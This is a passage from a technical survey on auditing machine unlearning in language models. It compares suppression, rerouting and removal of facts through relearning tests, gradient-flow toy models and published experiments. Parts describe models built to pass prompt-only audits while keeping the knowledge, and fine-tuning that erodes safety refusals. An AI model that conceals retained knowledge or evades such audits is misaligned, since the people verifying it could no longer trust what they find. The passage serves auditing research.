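An auditor choosing among three mechanisms might likewise need only two tests. A test of held-out recovery should distinguish removal from the other two, provided the items are independent. Fine-tuning on unrelated material might separate suppression from rerouting, though this prediction is much weaker. If both predictions held, each mechanism would produce a different pattern of results, and the auditor could tell them apart without knowing any of the model's weights.

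Cipresso proposes a measure of how well a set of perturbations $\Pi$ tells models apart:

$$\Delta(\Pi)=\inf_{\theta_1\neq\theta_2}\ \sup_{u\in\Pi}\ D\big(P_{\theta_1}(\cdot\mid u),\,P_{\theta_2}(\cdot\mid u)\big).$$

Here $P_\theta(\cdot\mid u)$ is the distribution of trajectories that model $\theta$ produces under perturbation $u$, and $D$ is a distance between distributions. For each pair of models, one finds the distance under the perturbation that separates them best, and $\Delta$ is the smallest of these distances. Cipresso takes $\Delta>0$ to mean that reconstruction is possible in principle. But if a model's parameters and responses vary continuously, $\Delta$ is always zero, because two different models can be arbitrarily similar. With three fixed candidates, there are only three pairs to compare, and the measure works as intended.

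Real mechanisms lie in between, because each is a family of models. A block can be strong or weak, and can sit in the last layer or a few layers earlier. The auditor needs to distinguish even the most similar pair of models from two different families, but confusing a strong block with a weak one would do no harm. The distance between families shrinks to zero at their edges. A model that has lost 99 per cent of a fact and blocks the rest will respond almost exactly like one that has lost all of it. A procedure needs a "can't tell" verdict for such cases, or should estimate how much of the fact survives instead of naming a mechanism.

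The measure also depends on which perturbations $\Pi$ contains. The distance between perfect suppression and removal may be zero for an auditor who can only send prompts, but large for one who can fine-tune the same model. If a provider refuses to train on the forgotten topic, the distance could fall back to zero, in which case no number of permitted runs would distinguish suppression from removal.

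An auditor who runs only the minimum number of tests also has little chance of noticing that the right answer isn't on the list, because two yes-or-no tests have four possible outcomes and three of them already belong to a mechanism. Extra tests can reveal that a model fits none of the candidates, as happened with Qwen2.5-VL-7B when its two exponents disagreed. They offer less protection against a developer who knows what they are and has trained the model to respond to them as a never-taught model would.

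## What learning dynamics predict about recovery curves

Gradient descent doesn't guarantee that a suppressed fact will return faster than a removed one, though the definitions suggest it should. A model with only two parameters provides a counterexample.

### A gate and its content

The model is an illustration made for this text. A behaviour has strength

$$y = g\cdot c ,$$

where $c$ is how much of the content the model stores and $g$ is how far a gate lets it through. At $y=1$ the model gives the full answer, and at $y=0$ it gives none. Relearning means reducing the loss $\tfrac12(1-y)^2$ by gradient flow, an idealised training with infinitely small steps in which each number moves downhill at a rate equal to the slope:

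$$\frac{dg}{dt}=c\,(1-y),\qquad \frac{dc}{dt}=g\,(1-y).$$

Each factor's speed depends on the size of the other. A nearly shut gate opens quickly if there is a lot of content behind it, and missing content grows quickly behind an open gate. The product rule gives the speed of the behaviour itself:

$$\frac{dy}{dt}=c\,\frac{dg}{dt}+g\,\frac{dc}{dt}=(g^2+c^2)(1-y).$$

The difference $\delta=g^2-c^2$ never changes, because

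$$\frac{d}{dt}(g^2-c^2)=2gc(1-y)-2cg(1-y)=0 .$$

Since $(g^2+c^2)^2=\delta^2+4y^2$, the speed can also be written as

$$\frac{dy}{dt}=\sqrt{\delta^2+4y^2}\;(1-y).$$

The right-hand side depends on $\delta$ only through $\delta^2$, so two models that start with the same $y$ and the same size of imbalance follow the same curve, whichever factor is smaller.

Suppose three interventions have each reduced the behaviour to $y=0.05$. The first has almost shut the gate, the second has deleted almost all the content, and the third has damaged both equally.

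| Start | $g$ | $c$ | Initial speed | Time to reach 0.5 | Time to reach 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blocked gate | 0.05 | 1 | 0.95 | 0.55 | 1.45 |
| Deleted content | 1 | 0.05 | 0.95 | 0.55 | 1.45 |
| Equal damage | 0.224 | 0.224 | 0.095 | 1.47 | 2.57 |

The blocked gate represents suppression and the deleted content represents removal. Their recovery curves are identical, so recovery speed alone can't distinguish the two. A never-taught reference model with an open gate and no content ($g=1$, $c=0$) needs 0.60 units of time to reach 0.5, and the suppressed model is barely faster. If a fact has been removed, a model should relearn it about as slowly as it would learn it for the first time, but the suppressed model does this too, so slow relearning isn't proof of removal here.

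The shape of the curve gives some information about where the damage is. If the damage is in one factor, recovery is fastest at the start and then slows. If both factors are equally damaged, recovery starts at a tenth of that speed, accelerates until $y=0.5$ and then slows, tracing an S-shaped curve. *Exact solutions to the nonlinear dynamics of learning* (2013) derived similar curves, with long plateaus followed by rapid improvement, for multilayer networks without nonlinear steps. In this model, a plateau followed by a jump means only that the damage is spread over both factors, not that something was blocking recovery and then stopped.

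### A second fact behind the same gate

Now let two facts, A and B, have separate contents but share the gate, so that $y_A=g\,c_A$ and $y_B=g\,c_B$. The intervention treated them alike, and the auditor fine-tunes on A only. This training does not change $c_B$, so B can improve only if the gate opens.

Training stops when $y_A=1$. Because $g^2-c_A^2$ still has its starting value, these two conditions determine $g$ and $c_A$. If the gate was blocked, training ends with $g\approx0.79$ and $c_A\approx1.27$, and B reaches $0.79\times1=0.79$. If the content was deleted, it ends with $g\approx1.27$ and $c_A\approx0.79$, and B reaches only $1.27\times0.05\approx0.06$. If both were damaged equally, B reaches 0.22. B's final score therefore rises with the amount of content that survived, which was 1, 0.05 and 0.22 in the three cases.

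The auditor also wouldn't have to wait for convergence. The speed of B, the held-out fact, is $c_Ac_B(1-y_A)$, which starts at 0.95 if the content is intact behind a blocked gate and at 0.0024 if the content is gone. The argument for measuring held-out recovery is that the two models differ by a factor of 400 on B, even though they are indistinguishable on the fact being trained.

A high score on B is much better evidence about B's content than a low score is. If the facts are independent, B can't recover unless its content survived. But B can stay low with its content intact, for instance if each fact has its own gate or if the fine-tuning can't change the gate. With the gate stuck at 0.05, an adapter attached only to the layers that store content would have to raise $c_A$ to 20 to restore A, and B would not change.

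Training on many facts at once makes a blocked gate recover faster than deleted content. If 24 facts share the gate and the loss is the sum over all of them, every fact pushes the gate open, but each content number is pushed only by its own fact. Each behaviour then moves at $(24c^2+g^2)(1-y)$, which starts at 22.8 for the blocked gate and about 1.0 for deleted content. The best reason to expect suppressed knowledge to return quickly in practice may be that one block usually covers many memories, so it can recover faster without being inherently easier to change.

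### Adding a diversion

Rerouting adds a further factor $r$, which is 1 when an input reaches its usual internal state and small when the model diverts it:

$$y=r\,g\,c,\qquad \frac{dy}{dt}=(g^2c^2+r^2c^2+r^2g^2)(1-y).$$

This equation is symmetric in its three factors, and gradient flow conserves $r^2-g^2$ and $g^2-c^2$. If one factor starts at 0.05 and the other two at 1, the recovery curve is the same whichever factor is damaged. If facts A and B share both the gate and the diversion, testing B distinguishes deletion from the other two interventions but not suppression from rerouting, because B reaches 0.07 after deletion and 0.83 after either of the others.

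An input that doesn't trigger the diversion breaks the symmetry. Suppose the intervention diverts questions in English, and the auditor asks about A in Welsh. Then $r=1$ for that wording, regardless of what happened to the English route, so the answer has strength $g\,c_A$.

| Damaged factor | A in English | A in Welsh | B in English, after training on A in English |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gate | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.83 |
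| Route | 0.05 | 1 | 0.83 |
| Content | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.07 |

Each mechanism now has a distinct set of results. Training the suppressed model on the Welsh question opens the gate, and the English question recovers completely. The rerouted model already answers the Welsh question correctly, so it has no error to learn from and the English answer stays at 0.05.

The test assumes that the gate treats both languages alike. If the block also applied only to English, exchanging $r$ and $g$ would change nothing the auditor could measure, and the auditor could distinguish suppression from rerouting only by inspecting the model's internals. The auditor may also never find a wording that avoids the diversion.

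### How much of this carries over to real networks

Researchers have solved a close relative of the two-factor model. Kunin, Raventós and colleagues (2024), in *Get rich quick*, study a network whose output is $a\,(w\cdot x)$, where $x$ is the input, $a$ is a single number like the gate and $w$ is a list of numbers like the content. They find the same conserved difference and the same square root in the speed. Their version also lets each layer learn at its own rate. With rates $\eta_g$ and $\eta_c$ for the gate and the content, the speed in the two-factor model becomes

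$$\frac{dy}{dt}=(\eta_g c^2+\eta_c g^2)(1-y),$$

so a blocked gate recovers twice as fast as deleted content if the gate's learning rate is twice as high. An auditor who fine-tunes through a provider's service may not know these rates.

When content is a list of numbers, it has a direction as well as a size, and training may have to change that direction. In the equations of Kunin and colleagues, the direction turns at a speed proportional to the gate divided by the size of the content. That ratio is 20 for an open gate with little content (1 divided by 0.05) and 0.05 for a blocked gate with a lot (0.05 divided by 1). If the stored content already points the right way, the two cases still recover equally fast. But a model with a strong wrong answer behind a blocked gate can take much longer to learn the right one than a model with almost no stored content. The removed fact then returns before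 the blocked one, which is the opposite of what an auditor would expect.

*Transformative or Conservative?* (Marcotte, Gribonval and Peyré, 2025) examines which quantities training conserves in the components of modern networks. An attention layer, which moves information between tokens, multiplies a query matrix $Q$ by a key matrix $K$, much as the gate multiplies the content. Gradient flow conserves the imbalance between them, $QQ^\top-KK^\top$. Ordinary training in small random batches conserves such quantities only approximately, with an error that grows with the number of steps and the square of the step size. Weight decay, a common setting that continually shrinks all weights, makes the imbalance fade.

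The laws apply within a block. For image networks built from residual blocks (blocks that add their output to their input, as a language model's layers also do), Marcotte and colleagues prove that no such law links the last weights of one block to the first weights of the next. So there is probably no exact law for $g^2-c^2$ when the gate is in the final layers and the fact is stored much earlier, and an exact tie between suppression and removal would be a coincidence in a real language model. The near-tie has a more general cause, which is that a small factor next to a large one learns quickly, whatever the two represent.

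The choice of optimiser matters more. Most language-model training uses Adam or a variant of it, which rescales each weight's step by the recent size of its gradient. Marcotte and colleagues analyse a simplified Adam in which every weight moves up or down at the same constant speed. They find no conserved quantity for two-layer linear networks or attention layers, except when each factor is a single number, as in the gate-and-content model, where training conserves $|g|-|c|$. Under this rule $dy/dt=g+c$ until the behaviour has fully recovered, so recovery still starts at the same rate, 1.05, whether the gate was blocked or the content deleted. With equal damage to both, it starts at 0.45, which is less than half as fast rather than a tenth as fast. After training on A, B reaches 0.63 if the gate was blocked and 0.08 if B's content was deleted.

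The advantage from training on 24 facts at once disappears, because the gate moves at the same speed however many facts are trained. Real Adam lies between the two rules. The speed of recovery therefore depends on the optimiser as well as the mechanism, but held-out recovery distinguishes the mechanisms under both rules. This seems a good reason for an auditor to give held-out items more weight and to run the never-taught reference with identical training settings.

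### Elasticity

Other researchers have tried to predict directly how fast fine-tuning undoes an intervention in a full language model. Ji, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Resist Alignment*, start from the fact that a model which predicts text well can also compress it well. They treat a trained model as a compressor of all its training data together: a large pretraining set $D_1$, a small alignment set $D_2$ (the examples of good behaviour) and an even smaller later set $D_3$, the perturbation. If $\gamma_i$ measures how badly the model compresses $D_i$, then as $D_3$ grows

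$$\frac{d\gamma_2}{dl}=\Theta\!\left(k\,\frac{d\gamma_1}{dl}\right),\qquad k=\frac{|D_1|}{|D_2|},\quad l=\frac{|D_3|}{|D_2|},$$

where $\Theta$ means "equal up to a constant factor". If the pretraining set is 100,000 times larger than the alignment set, the model's fit to the alignment data deteriorates roughly 100,000 times as fast. Ji and colleagues compare this to two springs joined end to end, where a pull stretches the weaker spring more, and call the effect elasticity.

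Their experiments look for two signs of it. They saved three versions of a model during one pass of fine-tuning, then trained earlier versions on the outputs of later ones and vice versa. Training later versions on earlier versions' outputs gave the lower training loss in all 27 comparisons, though in one the losses were 0.1719 and 0.1721. This is fairly weak evidence because the two directions use different texts, and the earlier versions' outputs may be easier to predict.

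In the other experiment, which is closer to an audit, Ji and colleagues trained models on 1,000 to 10,000 examples of safe answers or positive film reviews, then on 100 to 2,000 examples of the opposite. Models trained on more examples in the first stage scored higher at first and fell faster, before the decline slowed and their scores levelled off. The initial fall was steeper in larger models, and in versions of one small model that had seen more pretraining data.

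The predicted curve depends only on the sizes of the datasets and on an assumption about how the probabilities of different texts are distributed, which Ji and colleagues list as their main theoretical limitation. Two unlearning runs with equally many examples would get the same prediction, even if one had blocked the answers and the other had overwritten them. The theory also doesn't allow for removal, because it describes the model as compressing everything it ever trained on. Under this description, the pretraining data always pull the model back, and no later training can make it equivalent to a model that never saw them. A quick return to old behaviour fits elasticity, but an auditor can't use the theory to recognise an intervention that worked.

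*Continual Safety Alignment via Gradient-Based Sample Selection* (2026) extends the idea from whole datasets to single examples. It predicts that the examples with the largest gradients, where the aligned model's predictions differ most from the fine-tuning targets, contribute most to the reversion. This prediction depends on the model's current outputs as well as the data, but still not on the mechanism. In the gate-and-content model, the gradient on fact A has the same size whether the gate is blocked or the content is gone.

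### The fourth-power onset

Fine-tuning on harmless material, such as school mathematics problems, can also weaken a model's refusals. Springer, Lee and colleagues (2026) argue in *The Geometry of Alignment Collapse* that the training path starts out perpendicular to the directions in weight space that affect safety, then curves toward them. The perpendicular start is expected, because two unrelated directions among billions of weights are nearly always close to perpendicular.

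Write $\theta^*$ for the weights before fine-tuning, $v$ for the gradient of the fine-tuning loss at that point, and $H$ for the matrix of its second derivatives, which describes how the gradient changes as the weights move. After a short training time $t$,

$$\theta(t)-\theta^* = -t\,v+\frac{t^2}{2}Hv+O(t^3).$$

The damage to safety is approximately

$$\tfrac12\,(\theta-\theta^*)^\top F\,(\theta-\theta^*),$$

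where $F$, the Fisher information matrix, measures how strongly small changes in the weights alter the model's answers to safety-related prompts. Springer and colleagues then make three assumptions:

- Nearly all the sensitivity in $F$ lies in a few directions.
- The gradient $v$ has almost no component in those directions.
- The bending term $Hv$ does have one, of size at least $\gamma$ after weighting by $F$.

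Under these assumptions, the movement that harms safety grows as $\gamma t^2/2$. The damage is proportional to the square of that movement and grows as $\gamma^2t^4/8$. If the fine-tuning gradient instead overlaps with the sensitive directions from the start, the movement is proportional to $t$ and the damage to $t^2$. Doubling a short training run would multiply the damage by 16 in the first case and by 4 in the second. A fourth-power curve stays almost flat and then climbs steeply, which could explain why safety sometimes seems to fail suddenly.

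The proof has a gap. Its lower bound on the damage subtracts an error term of order $t^3$, which is larger than a term of order $t^4$ when $t$ is very small. The result still requires an argument that the cubic error vanishes or stays small. The small initial overlap must also become negligible before fourth-power growth is visible, so the law could hold at most over an intermediate range of $t$.

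Springer and colleagues' experiments don't test the curve, because they measure harmfulness only at the end of training. Testing the fourth power would require measuring it at many points during training. The experiments do confirm that $F$ is concentrated in a few directions. They also compare seven fine-tuning datasets on two small models by the harmfulness of the resulting answers, on a scale from 1 to 5. Full fine-tuning on bad medical advice raised Llama-3.2-3B's harmfulness from 1.11 to 3.65, while training on dialogue summaries raised it to 1.77. A score of how much the weight changes overlap with the sensitive directions mostly separated the dangerous datasets from the harmless ones. It failed for one dataset of ordinary instructions, which earlier researchers had selected for their tendency to break safety, and it was less clearly related to harm when the training used low-rank adapters.

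In this theory, the curve depends on the curvature around the starting weights and on the fine-tuning gradient. The mechanism could affect both, since a block in a few weights may well have a different $F$ from a diversion spread over many layers. But the theorem doesn't predict this difference, and the gate-and-content model shows that mechanisms need not differ in this way. In that model, the sensitivity of $y$ to the weights is $g^2+c^2$, which is 1.0025 whether the gate is blocked or the content is deleted. The sensitive direction is the gate's weight in the first case and the content's weight in the second, but an auditor who sees only the curve can't tell which. Measuring whether damage grows as $t^2$ or $t^4$ would show whether the fine-tuning data overlap with the safety training.

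The theory also describes the loss of safe answers, which is different from the return of a capability. If an intervention both removed some knowledge and taught the model to refuse, fine-tuning could remove the refusals exactly along the predicted curve and leave a model that tries to answer but gets it wrong. An auditor therefore has to score whether the answers are correct as well as whether the model refuses.

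### Alignment dynamics

Of these theories, the one by Huang, Chen and Dong (2026), in *Alignment Dynamics in LLM Fine-Tuning*, says most about hidden state. Let $S$ be the probability that the model gives an aligned answer, such as a refusal. In the simplest case the answer is a single token and training on one answer doesn't spill over to others. Let $a_i$ be the probability of answer $i$ given that the answer is aligned, $b_i$ its probability given that it isn't, and $q_i$ its share of the fine-tuning data. One training step of size $\eta$ then changes $S$ by approximately

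$$\eta\,S(1-S)\Big[\sum_i (a_i-b_i)\,q_i\;-\;S\sum_i a_i^2\;+\;(1-S)\sum_i b_i^2\Big].$$

The first sum is the driving force. It is positive if the training data resemble the model's aligned answers more than its non-aligned ones. The other two terms make up the rebound force, which doesn't involve the training data. The sum $\sum_i a_i^2$ is 1 if all the model's refusals use the same words and 0.1 if it chooses equally among ten refusals. For a model that refuses 90 per cent of the time and divides the remaining 10 per cent equally among ten other answers, the rebound force is −0.89 with one fixed refusal and −0.08 with ten equally likely refusals.

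Huang and colleagues tested this prediction by training models to refuse with four sets of answers, ranging from a single fixed sentence to refusals in ten styles. The models started equally safe, but those trained on narrower sets lost their safety faster, even when the later training was on ordinary instructions. An auditor could easily misread such a difference in speed, because two interventions that suppress the same knowledge in the same way may wear off at different speeds if one used more varied refusals.

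Another experiment shows that models with the same score can respond differently to further training. Huang and colleagues trained models towards a behaviour for varying lengths of time, trained them in the opposite direction until the score returned to its original level, and then repeated the first training. The longer the first round had been, the faster the models relearned. This held for all the behaviours, which included safe answers, harmful advice and the tone of film reviews.

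The models with matched scores still differed in their output probabilities. In one of three runs of the safety task on Gemma-2-2B, the average log-probability per token of the original safe answers was −1.376 in the model that had never had the first round, −1.152 after a first round of 128 steps, and −1.041 after 1,024. The reverse training had brought all the safety scores back to the starting level. After 1,024 steps, each token of those answers was on average about 40 per cent more probable than in the model without the first round. A pure pull back to the pretraining distribution, as in elasticity, doesn't explain a trace that grows with the length of earlier training. An auditor with output probabilities and the right texts to score could have found this trace without any fine-tuning.

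Under this theory, the curve can depend on what survives inside the model. Huang and colleagues apply it to unlearning by counting an answer as aligned if it doesn't reveal the target knowledge. Unlearning then raises $S$ but may leave the $b_i$ unchanged, so the rare answers that do reveal something are still correct. Training on related but harmless data can strengthen those answers and bring the knowledge back.

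The full version adds a kernel, which measures how much a training step on one prompt changes the answer to another. In the gate-and-content model, the kernel between A and itself is $g^2+c_A^2$, which is the same for suppression and removal. The kernel between A and B is $c_Ac_B$, which is 1 for suppression and 0.0025 for removal. So we can tell the two mechanisms apart by how training on one item affects another.

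Huang and colleagues derive their fine-tuning equation by assuming that the relative sizes of these kernel values stay roughly constant. The assumption fails in the gate-and-content model when both factors are damaged, because the kernel between A and B falls from half of A's own kernel to about a ninth of it during recovery. Huang and colleagues used very small learning rates and short runs, where the assumption is more plausible. They present their experiments as consistent with the theory, not as measurements of the two forces.

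They also limit the account to methods that change token probabilities directly, such as gradient ascent and negative preference optimisation. This excludes methods like RMU that train on internal activations, and so excludes the main examples of rerouting. The account also covers only knowledge that a model gained by fine-tuning, such as facts about invented people, whereas most of the hazardous knowledge an auditor would worry about comes from pretraining.

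## Experiments on models whose hidden state is known

Checking whether a diagnostic can distinguish suppression from removal requires models whose state the experimenter already knows. Judging by the gate-and-content model, held-out recovery should separate the two and relearning speed often won't, but a language model is far more complicated. Kaleem's experiment comes closest to a direct check because it runs the same diagnostics on models that hide a set of facts and on models that never learned them.

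### Kaleem's anchors

Kaleem used 48 invented people for the models to forget, 60 for them to retain, and 48 controls whom no model learned about. Each birth city is a single token, stated in six differently worded training sentences. The two models are GPT-2 Small, with 124 million weights in 12 layers, and Qwen3-0.6B-Base, with 596 million weights in 28 layers.

The models with a known state serve as anchors for judging the others. The present anchor learned all 108 cities and never went through unlearning, and the absent anchor is the never-taught reference. The suppressed anchors are copies of the present anchor that went through NPO with their lower layers frozen. Kaleem trained only the last one or three layers of GPT-2 and the last one or seven layers of Qwen3.

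Unlearning can nearly always lower accuracy further by damaging the whole model, so comparing a lightly trained model with a heavily trained one would confuse forgetting with damage. From each run, Kaleem therefore kept the earliest version that met three conditions:

- It names the right city for at most 15 per cent of prompts about the forgotten people.
- Its accuracy on the retained people is at least 80 per cent of the present anchor's.
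- Its perplexity, a measure of how badly it predicts ordinary text, is at most 1.2 times the present anchor's.

The suppressed anchors met these conditions easily, but the ordinary methods mostly had difficulty. Gradient difference never met them on either model. NPO met them in two of three runs on GPT-2. On Qwen3, Kaleem had to raise the perplexity limit to 1.35 after NPO failed in the first round. RMU failed on GPT-2 and only just succeeded on Qwen3, after more training than planned. The results for ordinary methods therefore come from only a few runs.

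### What separated the anchors

Each diagnostic gives every forgotten person a score, and AUROC compares these scores with those of the never-taught reference. The behavioural score records whether the model assigns the correct city the highest probability among the twelve. Its AUROC for the suppressed anchors was 0.52 to 0.55 on the training wording and 0.51 to 0.58 on new wordings, so answers to ordinary questions didn't reveal whether a fact was hidden or absent.

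The other diagnostics go beyond the model's top answer. The linear probe predicts the city from the activations on the last token of the prompt. The logit lens applies the model's final output step to an earlier layer to get the answer the model would produce if it stopped there. Kaleem took the highest value over the middle layers. For the relearning gain, Kaleem fine-tuned each model on half of the forgotten people and measured how much more its accuracy on the other half improved than when it was fine-tuned on control people. An outside auditor with fine-tuning access could run this test of held-out recovery.

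| AUROC against the never-taught reference | Suppressed anchors, both models | NPO, GPT-2 | NPO, Qwen3 | RMU, Qwen3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear probe, upper layers | 0.81–0.91 | 0.52–0.61 | 0.54–0.62 | 0.50–0.54 |
| Logit lens, middle layers | 0.88–1.00 | 0.51–0.55 | 0.32–0.42 | 0.76 |
| Relearning gain | 0.65–0.80 | 0.61–0.69 | 0.58–0.61 | 0.82 |

All three separate the suppressed anchors from the reference. This is almost guaranteed for the logit lens, because most of the suppressed anchors' middle layers are frozen copies of the present anchor's. The relearning result is more informative, because the construction does not ensure that training on 24 people's birth cities will restore those of another 24. It is also the weakest of the three, perhaps because of the comparison with control people. If training on anyone's birth city partly lifts the block, the comparison subtracts that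 part of the recovery.

Two studies have checked these diagnostics against known cases, so Kaleem's statement that nobody had done so is slightly too strong. *OpenUnlearning* (2025) tested twelve output-based measures on 30 models trained with a set of facts and 30 trained without them. *Measuring the Depth of LLM Unlearning via Activation Patching* (Lee, Kim and Jo, 2026) tested internal measures on pools of the same kind, using a model with about a billion weights. The logit lens separated the pools with an AUROC of 0.927. The paper's own method, which copies an unlearned model's activations into the original model and checks whether the original can still name the fact, reached 0.971. Neither study's pools include a model that holds the facts and hides them, which is the case an auditor most needs to recognise.

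Models whose hidden state is known can also expose a faulty test. An earlier, unpublished version of Kaleem's study counted a change as specific to the forgotten facts if activations for the forgotten people had moved at least 1.5 times as far as those for the controls. This rule rejected LEACE, a method that provably removes all linearly readable information about a concept, at every layer of GPT-2. On Qwen3, it accepted a suppressed anchor in which 27 of the 28 layers had not changed.

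### Conflicting results for NPO and RMU

On Qwen3, linear probes were not enough to certify removal by NPO or RMU. The probes recovered the forgotten cities with an accuracy of 11 to 17 per cent after NPO and 10 per cent after RMU, close to the 10 per cent in the never-taught reference. But after fine-tuning on half the people, both kinds of model recovered more of the other half than the reference did.

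The evidence from relearning is strong for RMU and weaker for NPO. With two groups of 48 scores, chance typically moves AUROC by up to about 0.06 from 0.5 (somewhat less if many scores tie), so a value of 0.58 is weak evidence by itself. All five NPO runs on the two models show an effect in the same direction, but they use the same 48 people. Kaleem ran the relearning test on only one of the three never-taught models, so we don't know how much the result varies between such models.

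Kaleem reports positions on a scale where 0 is the never-taught reference and 1 is the present anchor, and RMU's relearning gain is 3.2. The present anchor already answers nearly every question, so it has little to gain from relearning, and its gain is a poor unit of measurement. The 3.2 therefore doesn't mean that RMU left more knowledge than there was to begin with.

The RMU result looks like rerouting. A probe would find nothing in the diverted activations even if the weights still held the facts, and a little fine-tuning could undo the diversion for many facts at once. NPO is harder to classify. Under the logit lens, the forgotten answers were less probable than in the reference throughout the upper half of both networks, so NPO did more than block them at the last layer. It might have deleted part of each fact and suppressed the rest. Kaleem's anchors can't settle either case because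 none is a rerouted or partly erased model.

The experiment also does not test the predictions about curve shapes. The relearning gain is the difference in accuracy before and after training, so two models with the same gain could have had quite different recovery curves.

### An answer that is too improbable

The most consistent signal was the probability that a model gives to a forgotten person's true city, which Kaleem measured without fine-tuning or access to activations. The never-taught reference already gives that city a low probability, typically about 1 in 8,000 on GPT-2 and 1 in 90,000 on Qwen3, probably because training on other people taught the model to name some city with confidence. Every unlearned model gave it a far lower probability. The AUROC ranged from 0.10 to 0.17, so the reference gave the true city the higher probability in 83 to 90 per cent of pairs.

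A model that never learned where someone was born can't treat the true city differently from the other eleven, except by luck. If unlearning lowers the true city's probability far below what such a model would assign, the outputs still contain information about the fact, because they show which answer the training pushed down. In that case, the fact isn't fully removed by the definition used here, even if the model could never state it again.

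Some of the drop is unrelated to the forgotten facts, because unlearning can make a model worse at naming anyone's birth city. The drop for the control people, whose birth cities no model ever learned, measures this general effect. Kaleem measured the drops in nats, the unit of the natural logarithm. A drop of 1 nat divides the probability by about 2.7, and a drop of 10 nats by about 22,000.

| Model | Drop for control people | Further drop for forgotten people | Share that is general damage |
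|---|---|---|---|
| Suppressed anchors, GPT-2 | 10.0–14.1 | 8.6–22.7 | 38–54% |
| NPO, GPT-2 | 15.9–16.8 | 7.8–9.7 | 63–67% |
| Suppressed anchors, Qwen3 | 13.4–21.4 | 38.8–44.3 | 23–35% |
| NPO, Qwen3 | 10.0–14.6 | 13.2–31.5 | 30–43% |
| RMU, Qwen3 | 1.2 | 6.7 | 15% |

General damage accounts for about two thirds of NPO's effect on GPT-2, so an auditor who skipped the controls would badly overestimate the signal there. The part specific to the forgotten people is still clearly different from zero in every unlearned model, but training might have produced it by lowering the probability of the true city alone or of every city for those 48 people. Comparing the true city with the other eleven for the same person would distinguish these explanations. Someone could read the forgotten answer from the probabilities only if training had lowered the true city alone.

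The signal flagged the suppressed anchors for both NPO and RMU, so it can show that a model differs from one that never learned the facts, but it can't show whether the intervention blocked, diverted or damaged them.

### Matched retraining on a larger set of models

In *Unlearning as Distribution Restoration*, Yang and Yeung (2026) ran a broader comparison of 820 unlearned models with retrained references. They taught eight invented facts to nine small models from five families, four to be forgotten and four to be kept, and repeated this with five random seeds. For each of the 45 combinations of model and seed, they retrained a reference without the four facts to be forgotten.

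The main finding is that some unlearned models still held some of the knowledge they were trained to forget. They looked close to the reference on the wordings used in training. But on new wordings of the same facts, their loss averaged 2.82 nats below that of a model that never learned them, so they gave the right words roughly 17 times the probability that such a model would.

Kaleem describes this gap as the same phenomenon as the over-suppressed answers, but it goes in the opposite direction. Another result from Yang and Yeung agrees with Kaleem's. At matched levels of forgetting, gradient ascent and NPO pushed the forgotten facts well past the reference, to losses that a model never taught those facts wouldn't have. An unlearned model can therefore fall short of the reference or overshoot it, and an auditor has to test new wordings as well as the ones used in training.

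Yang and Yeung also retrained the reference three times in one model from each family to measure how much its loss on individual facts varies. The 90th percentile of the difference between two retrainings ranged from 0.82 to 2.92 nats across families, with a median of 0.93. A gap of 2 nats on a single fact could therefore be a real effect in one family but within retraining noise in another.

Fine-tuning itself adds variation. In their round-trip test, Yang and Yeung retaught each unlearned model the forgotten facts, then measured how far it was from the original model on retained facts and ordinary text. They had planned to fail any model that differed by more than 0.5 nats. The retrained reference failed in 38 of 45 cases, and even the original model, which already knew all the facts, drifted past the limit in 31. Drift generally grew with training length, so a fixed limit mostly measures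 how long the auditor trained. The limit has to come from a reference that goes through the same fine-tuning.

Yang and Yeung also built two models designed to fool tests that only run prompts. The first keeps all the knowledge but subtracts 10 from the raw scores of the supposedly forgotten answers' tokens just before the output. It passed every such test in 12 of 45 cases, because the penalty happened to bring the answers close to the reference level. The over-suppression signal therefore depends on the developer suppressing the answers too strongly, and someone who knows about it could choose a smaller penalty. Yang and Yeung expect relearning to expose this model immediately.

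The second system sends any prompt that names a forgotten subject to the untouched base model, and every other prompt to the model that learned the facts. It answers questions about forgotten subjects exactly as a model that never learned them would, yet the study's main test rejected it in 35 of 45 cases. Learning the new facts had also slightly changed the trained model's answers about unfamiliar subjects, so the system's answers about forgotten subjects no longer resembled its answers about other unknown ones. This system is the study's closest example of a rerouted model, but it switches between two separate networks, so fine-tuning it wouldn't show how a diversion inside one network responds.

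### When one small change brings a feature back

Samanta, Singh and Chaudhuri (2026), in *Hidden, Not Deleted*, used networks small enough to trace every contribution. Each network compresses 16 numbers into four, then estimates the original 16 from those four. Each of the 16 numbers is a feature that is present in about a tenth of inputs. Because 16 features share four dimensions, some have to overlap. The researchers trained 1,500 networks to stop outputting one feature, B, while still outputting the rest. They used 100 networks for each of 15 angles between the internal directions of B and another feature, A.

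In the most thoroughly tested case, A and B point in exactly opposite directions. Deleting B's direction would also delete A's, but an output can still suppress B alone because it adds a constant (a bias) to its score and then replaces any negative result with zero. Suppression left B's score below zero for almost every input. The AUROC for distinguishing inputs that contain B from those that don't fell to 0.505, about the same as guessing.

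Samanta and colleagues then restored only B's bias to its value before the suppression, which raised the AUROC to 0.815. At a false-alarm rate of about 1 per cent, the repaired output detected 35.5 per cent of the inputs that contained B. Restoring this single parameter recovered part of the lost ability, but the outputs were still poor estimates of how large B was.

Another repair, which took the absolute value of the score instead of cutting off its negative part, made B's output much larger without recovering anything. The output was even larger for inputs that contained A but not B, and the AUROC fell to 0.159. An auditor who fine-tunes a model and sees more confident answers about a forgotten topic could likewise mistake that confidence for recovered knowledge, so the test needs questions to which the recovered answer would be wrong.

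Restoring the bias worked well only when the compressing layer stayed fixed and the output had a single layer. With an extra trainable layer, this repair reached only 0.538. When the compressing layer could learn as fast as the output during suppression, the repair reached 0.501, and a linear probe could barely detect B either.

The training meant to preserve everything else was partly the cause. In a follow-up, Samanta and colleagues trained only the other 15 outputs, with no loss on B's output. B's contribution to the compressed layer shrank from 0.2 to 0.0025, because B was unrelated to the other features and only interfered with reconstructing them. When they kept B out of the inputs during this training, its contribution stayed at 0.2. A more flexible probe could still detect B after this shrinkage, with an AUROC of 0.718, but a little added noise reduced this to 0.506.

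Language models may not behave this way, and the repair used a saved copy of the old bias that an outside auditor wouldn't have. But the result suggests that Kaleem's suppressed anchors are an easy case, because their frozen layers protect the facts as the fixed compressing layer protects B. Ordinary unlearning often trains the earlier layers too and usually includes a term for retained material, so it could weaken a fact while hiding it.

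### Password-locked models

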